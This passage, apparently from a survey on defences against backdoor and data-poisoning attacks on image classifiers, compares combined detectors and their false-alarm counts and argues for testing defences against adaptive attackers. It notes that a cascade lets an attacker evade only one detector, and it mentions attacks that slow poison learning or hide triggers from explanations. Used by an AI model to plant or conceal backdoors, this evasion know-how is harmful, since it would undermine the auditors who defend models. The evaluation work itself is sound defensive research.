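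Combining detectors also changes the number of false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are poisoned, and that each detector finds 80% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of clean images. With independent errors, the expected results are:

| Rule | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80 | 495 |
| Flag if either detector does | 96 | 965 |
| Flag only if both do | 64 | 25 |
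| Loose first detector, then the other | 76 | 149 |

In the last row, the auditor has lowered the first detector's threshold so that it finds 95% of the poison but also flags 30% of clean images. The second detector then checks only the flagged images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest this kind of screening to save computation. It also avoids most false alarms, but an attacker needs to evade only one of the detectors. To make evasion harder, the auditor has to run both on every input and accept more false alarms.

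### Testing a defence before trusting its detection rate

Researchers should test a defence against attacks that target the assumption it relies on. *SoK* examined 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, but it also says that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know them. Many of the 58% may have discussed such an attacker without trying hard to build the attack.

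*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports a reasonable test of its own defence. The defence relies on a network learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so the researchers designed an attack to slow that learning. The attack succeeded on 99.99% of triggered images without the defence and on none with it. The first figure matters as much as the second, because stopping an attack that hardly worked would prove little. But people who test their own defence have little reason to keep looking for attacks that beat it. A stronger test would have an independent team study the defence and try to defeat it.

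The test should also cover a wide range of poisoning rates, including zero, where every flag is a false alarm. At low rates, clusters may be too small to find, and at high rates the poison may no longer look unusual. *SoK* tested the Spectral Signatures defence on CIFAR-100 and found that, after it was applied, attacks still succeeded on average on 41% of triggered images when 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, and on 95% when 20% was poisoned.

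These poor figures come from a harsh test. If an attacker relabels all the poisoned images as one of the 100 classes, they already make up a third of that class at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and about 95% at a rate of 20%, which leaves Spectral Signatures little chance of detecting them. A published detection rate is hard to interpret unless we also know what share of the target class was poisoned.

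Tests should also cover varied data and attacks. *SoK* found that over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and only about 20% on ImageNet, and that most tests used relabelled images with visible triggers. Only nine of the 183 papers it reviewed measured how stealthy the attacks were. An auditor should look for repeated runs, because in *SoK*'s ten runs of the same attack on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. Researchers should set any detection threshold before the test.

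No one appears to have published an adaptive attack on SpRAy, so its robustness to attackers who know it is untested. Researchers could start by running SpRAy and Heatmap Clustering on the poisoned datasets that defeated SPECTRE, and on networks trained to hide their triggers from explanations. Loss correlations also need to be tested against an attacker who targets them directly.

Another missing comparison is a count of the poisoned images that both attribution clustering and activation clustering miss. Separate totals for each method don't show whether they miss the same images. In Schulth and colleagues' traffic-sign test with 5% of the class poisoned and relabelled, Heatmap Clustering missed about eight poisoned images, and Activation Clustering may have found all of them or none.
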